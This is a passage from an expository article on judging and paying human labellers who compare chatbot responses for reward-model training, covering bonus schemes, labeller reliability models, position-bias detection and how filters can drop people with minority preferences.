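| Change in effort rate | Added by the threshold bonus, on average | Added by linear pay, on average |
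|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | $0.06 | $1.80 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | $4.33 | $1.80 |
| 0.9 to 1 | $1.99 | $1.80 |

The threshold bonus strongly rewards extra effort from labellers near the pass mark, but barely rewards it from those far below. For example, a labeller who reads nothing gains six cents by starting to read one pair in ten. Under linear pay, the same improvement earns the same amount wherever the labeller starts.

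Liu and colleagues measure each rule by its shortfall, which is how much less the company gains than if it could observe effort directly. With many checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

threshold bonus: 1 / √(I × n × log n)

linear pay: 1 / (I × n)

I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about effort. Going from 25 checks to 100 divides the shortfall by about 2.4 under a threshold bonus and by 4 under linear pay. The paper also proves that no other pay rule can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than linear pay.

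The threshold bonus does worse because, as the number of checks grows, a labeller slightly above the pass mark becomes almost certain to receive it, so labellers can reduce their effort to just above that mark. An earlier analysis found threshold bonuses to be the best rule, but it allowed only a limited number of effort levels, so labellers could not make small reductions.

If a labeller passes each check with probability (1 + cη)/2, the Fisher information is

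I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

c is 0.9 for the known-answer questions above, 0.8 for repeats on which a careful labeller guesses 20% of the time, and 0.16 for expert audits of pairs that split 70 to 30. At η = 0.9, one known-answer question is therefore worth about 1.8 repeats or 90 expert audits. Better checks and better pay rules reinforce each other because the shortfall depends on both I and n.

These theoretical formulas aren't enough for a company to choose a rule. They describe how the shortfall shrinks but not its size, so they don't show which rule is better with 20 checks. The model also assumes that everyone who doesn't read picks at random. But if pay depends on repeats, someone who always picks the longer response could earn the maximum without reading anything.

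The experiment with 90 labellers doesn't settle whether bonuses work, because everyone in it could earn the same bonus. To find out, a company could randomly assign labellers to a flat rate, a threshold bonus or linear pay with the same average cost. It should then compare their work on checks that don't affect pay, since labellers may learn to do well on the checks that affect it.

### Warnings before a label is saved

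Some projects try to catch mistakes while the labeller is still looking at the pair. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to compare messages that AI systems had written for users. Labellers marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, chose the better one and explained why. Each person judged only six pairs, too few to screen for people who always gave the same answer.

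The form required at least 12 words of explanation, and at least six more for each fault that a labeller marked. It also showed a warning in three situations:

- the labeller preferred a message that they had marked as the only one leaking information
- they declared a tie after marking different faults in the two messages
- they tried to save the pair after less than 90 seconds

Labellers could dismiss these warnings, which is sensible because each can have an innocent explanation. For example, a message with a small leak may still be better than one that leaves out everything the recipient needs. The 90-second limit is less well designed because it ignores the length of the pair. Someone reading 500 words a minute could read 750 words in that time, so the limit would interrupt careful people on short pairs and miss rushed work on long ones.

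Labellers also received help from an AI system, but only after submitting their own verdict and explanation. The system listed the information in each message without judging whether sharing it was appropriate, and labellers could then revise their answers. This order makes it harder for labellers to let the system decide, though they could still rush the first verdict and correct it using the list. Comparing first and final answers would show who did this regularly.

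After collection, Tamber and colleagues used a language model to flag vague or contradictory explanations. They reviewed the labellers flagged most often and removed all the work of those they confirmed as low-quality. They also removed clearly rushed cases. In the final dataset, pairs of labellers agreed on the better message 78% of the time.

That figure can't show whether the warnings helped, because the researchers had chosen pairs on which most of their AI judges already agreed and had removed poor work before calculating it. Warnings could also teach careless labellers to tick boxes that don't contradict each other. A fairer test would be to show the warnings to a random half of labellers and compare the two halves on known-answer questions before removing anyone.

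## Estimating each labeller's reliability and acting on it

Known-answer questions and repeats make a project more expensive, because the developer pays for labels that serve mainly as checks. When several people judge the same pairs, the developer can also estimate each labeller's reliability from the pattern of agreement among their ordinary labels. A labeller who reads the responses will usually agree with others who read them more often than one who guesses.

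### Error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out a way to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records, where anyone checking may not know the true answer. The EM algorithm starts with a guess, then alternates between estimating each observer's error rates from the likely answers and using those error rates to update the answers.

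To apply it to pairwise preferences, assume for now that one response in every pair is truly better. Each labeller then has two rates:

- α is the chance that they choose left when the left response is better.
- β is the chance that they choose right when the right response is better.

Raykar and Yu (2012) use this model for labels with two possible values in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*. Their version of the algorithm would work as follows for preferences.

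1. For each pair, take the share of labellers who chose left as a first estimate of the chance that the left response is better.
2. Estimate α and β for every labeller from those chances.
3. Use everyone's α and β to recalculate the chance for each pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 allows one reliable labeller to outvote two unreliable ones. Suppose a labeller with α = β = 0.9 chooses left, and two with α = β = 0.6 choose right. If each side is equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of left are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, even though a simple majority would choose right.

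Someone who always presses left has α = 1 and β = 0, so their choice multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them unchanged. This helps in the earlier example, where two labellers who always press left outvote the only one who reads, because the algorithm gives those two α = 1 and β = 0 in the first round. However, if the algorithm also estimates how often the left response is better, it gets 83% from their votes and keeps favouring left for every pair. A developer who shuffled the sides can fix this figure at 50%, and the algorithm then moves towards the choices of the labeller who reads.

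### The spammer score

Raykar and Yu call someone a spammer if their labels don't depend on the true answer. They combine the two rates into one score:

spammer score = (α + β − 1)²

Despite the name, a low score indicates a spammer.

| Labeller | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the better response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chooses the better response 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
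| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always chooses the worse response | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A labeller who flips a coin and one who always presses the same button both score zero, because their labels give no information about which response is better. A labeller who reverses every answer scores one, because their labels are as informative as perfect ones.

The score is closely related to the effort rate η. Suppose a labeller reads a share η of the pairs and picks the better response on those with probability a. On the rest, they press left with probability b. Then

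α + β − 1 = [ηa + (1 − η)b] + [ηa + (1 − η)(1 − b)] − 1 = η(2a − 1)

The button habit b cancels out, so a labeller who is always right when they read scores η², whichever button they press the rest of the time.

Accuracy lacks this property. If 98% of responses in a safety project are harmless, someone who always presses "harmless" is 98% accurate but has a spammer score of zero.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the Dawid-Skene method to language model training. It rates each labeller by their average accuracy across the possible true answers. With two options, this is (α + β)/2, where α and β are the labeller's accuracy when the first and second options are correct. Someone who flips a coin therefore gets 0.5, and someone who always gives the wrong answer gets 0. The paper claims that this rating doesn't unfairly penalise people who judged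 many ambiguous pairs. This seems doubtful, because if the algorithm assigns each option a 50% chance of being correct, it counts any label on that pair as half right and half wrong, which pulls the labeller's rating towards 0.5.

### Adding reliability to Bradley-Terry

The basic Dawid-Skene model gives a labeller the same error rates on every pair, but most people make more mistakes when two responses are close. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, allow for this in a model called Crowd-BT, which adds a reliability term q to the Bradley-Terry model:

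P(labeller prefers response 1) = q × σ(r₁ − r₂) + (1 − q) × σ(r₂ − r₁)

Here q, the Crowd-BT value, is the chance that the labeller agrees with the true preference. Chen and colleagues write it as η, which is easy to confuse with the effort rate. The two are related by q = (1 + effort rate)/2, so an effort rate of 0.8 corresponds to q = 0.9. A labeller who flips a coin has an effort rate of 0 but a q of 0.5, so a developer who mistook q for the effort rate would think that this labeller was reading half the pairs.

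Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 100 simulated items, with ten labellers judging each of 400 pairs. When the average q was 0.67, plain Bradley-Terry put 80% of item pairs in the right order and Crowd-BT put 87%. When the average was 0.33, so that most labellers tended to reverse their answers, Crowd-BT got only 11% right because it treated the majority's direction as correct. Setting each labeller's starting q from their results on five pairs with known answers raised this to 90%.

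The gain on real data was smaller. In a project where 624 people judged which of two texts was harder to read, Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.8%. The labellers were already fairly good, so there was less to correct.

Reliability estimates can also help decide who should judge the next pair. In another simulation, Chen and colleagues chose each comparison only to learn about the items, not the labellers. Accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because the method could assign many pairs to bad labellers without identifying them.

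### A position term for each labeller

Crowd-BT has no term for a preferred side, so a labeller who always presses left looks like one who flips a coin. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, model the side directly. They record a left-hand choice as +1 and a right-hand choice as −1, and assume that

choice = θ(left) − θ(right) + γ + ε

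θ is an item's score, which all labellers share. γ is the labeller's position term, which is positive if they favour the left, and ε is random error. Careful labellers shouldn't favour either side, so Xu and colleagues assume that γ is zero for most people. The exceptions include people who always click one side and people who do so only when they are tired or can't decide.

One way to use this assumption is the LASSO, a form of regression that penalises every nonzero position term. When the penalty is high, all the terms are zero. As the analyst lowers it, the first terms to become nonzero are those of the labellers whose choices are hardest to explain without a position term. Deciding when to stop is difficult, because a low enough penalty would flag careful labellers too.

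Xu and colleagues choose the stopping point with a knockoff filter, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged labellers who were flagged wrongly. It works roughly like this:

1. For each labeller, construct a fake position term, or knockoff. It has the same correlations with the other terms as the real one does, but no effect of its own on the labeller's choices.
2. Lower the penalty and record whether the real term or its knockoff becomes nonzero first, and how early.
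3. For a labeller with no position bias, the two are equally likely to come first. The number of knockoffs that win early therefore estimates how many unbiased labellers have real terms that win early.
4. Flag the labellers whose real terms won early, using the most lenient cutoff at which early knockoff wins are at most 10% as numerous as early real wins.

For example, if 30 real terms and three knockoffs win before the cutoff, the ratio is 10% and the filter flags the 30 labellers. The 10% is an average over many uses of the method, so a single list could contain a higher share of mistakes.

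A stricter version adds one to the number of knockoff wins, so with a 10% target it can never flag fewer than ten people. One list in the paper has only six, so Xu and colleagues must have used the less strict version for it. The less strict version's guarantee is weak for short lists. For a list of six, it would allow about 1.6 wrongly flagged people, whereas a true 10% limit would allow 0.6.

### From simulated labellers to real ones

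Xu and colleagues simulated 150 labellers comparing 16 items. Fifty had a position bias, and the other 100 made ordinary mistakes at rates from 10% to 40%. The filter was set to a target of 10% unbiased labellers among those it flagged. It found 48 to 50 of the biased labellers on average, and the actual share of unbiased labellers among those flagged was between 9.7% and 12.6%.

These results seem too good for the weakest bias, which affected 10% of choices. If each labeller judged all 120 possible pairs, the bias would determine 12 choices but change only about six of them, all towards the same side. Ordinary mistakes would typically move an unbiased labeller's count for that side by three to five. The filter could hardly have found nearly all the biased labellers from so small a difference, so the simulated bias may have been stronger than the description implies.

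Xu and colleagues then applied the filter to four real datasets.

| Question | Labellers | Flagged | Some of the flagged records (left–right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which person is older? | 94 | 17 | 63–0, 0–30, 213–66 |
| Which text is harder to read? | 346 | 6 | 6–0, 22–8, 7–22 |
| Which version of a picture is better? (results for one picture) | 342 in the whole study | 20 | 55–0, 96–0, 20–11 |
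| Which university is more attractive? | 340 | 36 | 148–0, 253–324, 1–0 |

The labeller who recorded 55 lefts and no rights was clearly not labelling carefully. A careful labeller would choose the same side 55 times in a row about once in 18 quadrillion records. In the picture study, all the flagged labellers with completely one-sided records had answered left. Xu and colleagues found that the platform had preselected the left button, so people could move on without choosing anything. Removing the default would probably have prevented much of the problem.

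The record of 22 lefts and eight rights is much less certain. About 1.6% of careful labellers would choose the same side at least 22 times in 30 comparisons, which would be five or six people in a group of 346. The university labeller who made only one choice, on the left, is an even weaker case, because every record of one comparison is completely one-sided.

Two labellers in the reading study each chose left six times out of six, but the filter flagged only one of them, so it must be using something besides the totals. The flagged labeller had agreed with the overall ranking on three of the six pairs, and the other had agreed on five. Xu and colleagues present this difference in treatment as an advantage over a simple threshold. It is reasonable if the ranking is right, since the better answer may have been on the left in five of the second labeller's pairs. But when a labeller has judged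 only a few pairs, disagreeing with the majority can get them flagged for position bias.

After flagging labellers, Xu and colleagues recalculate the scores with a position term for each of them. In the age study, this brought the order of several closely matched photographs nearer to the true ages. The correction suits someone who chose left 253 times and right 324 times, whose labels are mostly useful. For the person who chose left 55 times, dropping the labels would be better. Their position term can explain every choice only if the items have equal scores, so their labels still pull the scores together.

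The model also needs items that appear in several comparisons, or pairs that several people label. In chatbot data, each response often appears in only one pair, which only one person judged. The two responses' scores can then fit any choice perfectly, leaving nothing for the position term to explain. A developer could use a reward model's scores in place of θ, because those scores depend on features that many responses share.

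### When an unusual taste looks like carelessness

Dawid-Skene, Crowd-BT and the model of Xu and colleagues all assume that one order is correct for everyone. This is reasonable for ranking people by age but much less so for ranking chatbot responses. The models can therefore rate a labeller with minority tastes as unreliable.

Suppose ten careful labellers judge the same 100 pairs. In 50 pairs, one response contains an error, and all ten choose the correct one. In the other 50, both responses are correct but one is longer. Eight labellers always choose the longer response and two always choose the shorter one, so each of the two agrees with the majority on only 50 pairs. Crowd-BT gives them q = 0.5 and their spammer score is zero, the same as for a labeller who chose at random.

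The model then gives no weight to the labels from the two people who choose shorter responses. The longer response had 80% of the labels on the length pairs, but it now has 100% of the labels that count, so its lead in the scores grows much too large. Ignoring these two people's labels fits the data better than treating all ten people as careful, because the model can't otherwise account for two people consistently choosing shorter responses.

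The result is even worse if the dataset contains only the length pairs. The two labellers then disagree with the majority every time, so Crowd-BT gives them q = 0 and counts each of their votes for a short response as a vote for the long one. Chen and colleagues describe this reversal as correcting malicious or poorly informed labellers. For preference data, it would be safer to keep q at or above 0.5 unless the developer has confirmed that a labeller misread the scale.

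Agreement with the majority can't separate this minority from careless labellers, but checks from earlier sections can:

| Labeller | Agrees with the majority | Chooses left | Makes the same choice on swapped repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, prefers long responses | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Careful, prefers short responses | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always presses left | 50% | 100% | 0% |

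A developer who wants the average person's preference will still get the wrong average if they remove people with unusual views, because those people are part of the population being averaged. Narimanzadeh and colleagues treat the population's mean opinion as the truth, and compare this with American obscenity law, which relied on the judgement of an "average person" applying community standards.

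### What filters remove in practice

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of scoring labellers on two datasets that still included labellers the original researchers had identified as spammers. In DICES, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated the safety of 350 items on a three-point scale. In a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, 207 people, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions on a seven-point scale.

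One of the methods, MACE, closely resembles the effort-rate model. It assumes that a labeller either gives the correct answer or follows a personal habit, such as always answering "no". The other two, CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa, depend on how well each labeller agrees with others.

Fleisig and colleagues removed the labellers each method scored lowest and counted how many of all the labellers the method had classified correctly. Removing nobody classifies about 85% of labellers correctly in DICES and 81% in the survey. In DICES, MACE and Cohen's kappa improved on this when they removed only a few people, and did best when they removed 2% to 4%. In the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% of labellers moved the average answers away from those of the genuine labellers.

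The spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer almost every time rather than answer at random. Filters based on agreement can miss them, because someone who always gives the most common answer often agrees with others. This should be less of a problem with pairwise preferences, since shuffling which response appears on which side limits the agreement of someone who always picks the same side to about 50%.

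The finding about constant answers is somewhat circular. The original researchers identified spammers partly by how they labelled, so they may have been more likely to notice people who always gave the same answer. The two datasets also contain ratings and survey answers, not choices between responses. Still, the results are a good reason not to remove the bottom 10% or 20% of labellers by default.

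### Estimating taste and effort separately

The simplest remedy is to test only for position bias, by checking whether each labeller chooses the left-hand response about 50% of the time, without considering agreement with other labellers. This would catch a labeller who always presses the same button without flagging those with minority preferences, but it would miss one who chooses at random.

A more ambitious remedy is to model each labeller's preferences separately. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes each labeller as having their own unobserved reward function. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that a single reward model cannot always represent people who want different things. But as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, research on diverse preferences usually assumes that every answer expresses a preference. *Reliability-Aware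 LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* does estimate reliability, but it assumes one true preference for each comparison.

The two approaches could fit together in one formula:

P(labeller chooses left) = η × σ(their score for left − their score for right) + (1 − η) × b

Each labeller would have an effort rate η, a button habit b and their own scores for the responses. Estimating all of these scores separately would take far too many labels. A developer could instead start from a shared reward model and estimate a few adjustments for each labeller, such as how much they value brevity, keeping the adjustments small for labellers who have given few labels.

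Weak preferences would still be hard to distinguish from low effort. One labeller might read half the pairs and guess on the rest, while another reads everything but feels half as strongly as average, so that the second labeller's score gaps are half as large. If careful people prefer the better response in a pair 80% of the time, the first labeller picks it 65% of the time and the second 67%. If careful people prefer it 99% of the time, the figures are about 75% and 91%. A few dozen pairs with clear answers would therefore be enough to tell the two labellers apart, while thousands of close pairs might not be.

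A personal model can also record a misunderstanding of the instructions as a taste. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass consistency checks, because they have a real preference about a question the developer didn't ask. In that case, the developer should rewrite the instructions instead of modelling that labeller's taste.

Personal models need many comparisons from each person, including some on which people's tastes differ. Zhang and colleagues designed the Community Alignment dataset with this in mind. In their example, a chatbot user is struggling with a loss, and some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith while others would prefer a secular one. If both responses are secular, neither group can show its preference, and a religious labeller may have to guess.

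In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four responses generated in the usual way contained none that reflected traditional values, or none that emphasised security over self-expression. Asking a model to write four responses representing diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. More varied responses should also make reliability easier to judge, since labellers with less common values would have to guess less often.

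### Removing labellers or giving them less weight

Suppose a developer has good estimates of effort. They can remove the least reliable labellers, or keep everyone and give some labels less weight.

On close calls, a developer needs about 1/η² times as many labels from someone with effort rate η as from a careful labeller, so the information in each label is roughly proportional to η². A label from someone who reads half the pairs therefore carries about a quarter as much information as a careful one. On pairs that careful people decide 80% to 20%, it carries only about 18% as much.

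The best weight for a vote differs from its value. On close calls, the developer should weight each vote in proportion to η, so a labeller at half effort gets half a vote. The next table shows how many careful labels it would take to match 100 careful labels combined with 100 less careful ones.

| Effort rate of the other 100 | Count everyone equally | Remove the other 100 | Weight votes by effort |
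|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 162 | 100 | 164 |
| 0.5 | 113 | 100 | 125 |
| 0.2 | 72 | 100 | 104 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Removing people with an effort rate of 0.8 would waste a lot of useful labels. At 0.2, removal is much better than counting everyone equally and almost as good as weighting. Weighting is never worse in this table, but it has little advantage over removal when those people hardly read at all.

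However, multiplying each label's loss by a weight doesn't fully correct the scores. If careful people prefer a response 80% of the time, labellers at half effort choose it 65% of the time. Giving the second group half weight produces a blended share of 75%, so the score gap is still too small. Including each person's effort rate in the formula for the probability of their choice, as Crowd-BT does with q, avoids this.

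These comparisons also assume that the developer knows the effort rates. If the rates are estimated from 20 known-answer questions that careful people get right 95% of the time, about 14% of labellers whose true effort rate is 0.8 would have an estimate below 0.6. A rule that removed everyone below 0.6 would discard all of these labellers' work. Weighting would keep their work but give it too little influence, and moving uncertain estimates towards the group average would reduce that error.

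Raykar and Yu argue for removing unreliable labellers. Their algorithm, SpEM, starts by assuming that every labeller is probably a spammer, and estimates from the data how strong that assumption should be for each one. It then removes the labellers for whom the assumption remains strong and recalculates everything without them. They report that it was at least as accurate as earlier methods while using far fewer labellers. But they studied labels with a correct answer, whereas removing someone from preference data also removes their tastes.

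### Whose preferences disappear

Removing or down-weighting labellers changes whose preferences the reward model learns. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from people with different preferences doesn't recover a neutral human preference. The resulting score depends on who took part and how the developer combined their choices. A reliability filter is part of how those choices are combined, even if the developer intended it only as quality control.

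Suppose a pool of 1,000 labellers includes 50 who answer at random and 100 careful people with the minority taste in the earlier example. Both groups agree with the majority half the time. If the developer removes the 50 people with the lowest agreement, about 33 of them will be careful people with the minority taste and about 17 will be careless. Removing those careful people adds to the bias from deleting people who sincerely give constant answers. Similar filtering changed many of the majority verdicts on harm that Ghafouri and colleagues studied.

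A filter meant to remove careless labellers can also remove people who disagree with the majority, and comparing the nationality or age of the removed labellers with that of the rest may not reveal this. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang and colleagues found that the values people preferred in chatbot responses varied widely within every country. A filter could therefore remove most people with traditional values and leave the balance of countries unchanged. A better check is to compare how the two groups did on known-answer questions and on repeated comparisons with the response order swapped. If the removed labellers did about as well as the rest, the filter has probably removed them for disagreeing.

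There is little direct evidence on whether filtering labellers improves a reward model. Chen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tested their methods on rankings of texts, photographs and universities, and Fleisig and colleagues measured how filtering changed the distribution of answers, but none of them trained a reward model. Studies that remove suspicious pairs don't settle the question either, because removing a labeller also removes their labels on ordinary pairs.

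To test whether removing or down-weighting flagged labellers helps, a developer could train four reward models: one on all the labels, one without the flagged labellers, one with their labels down-weighted, and one with an equal number of labels removed from randomly chosen people. The last model shows how much of any change comes from having less data. The test labels should come from a separate group who passed known-answer questions. Choosing that group by agreement with the majority would favour the model trained on the most conformist labellers. The developer should also report the results separately for people with different tastes.
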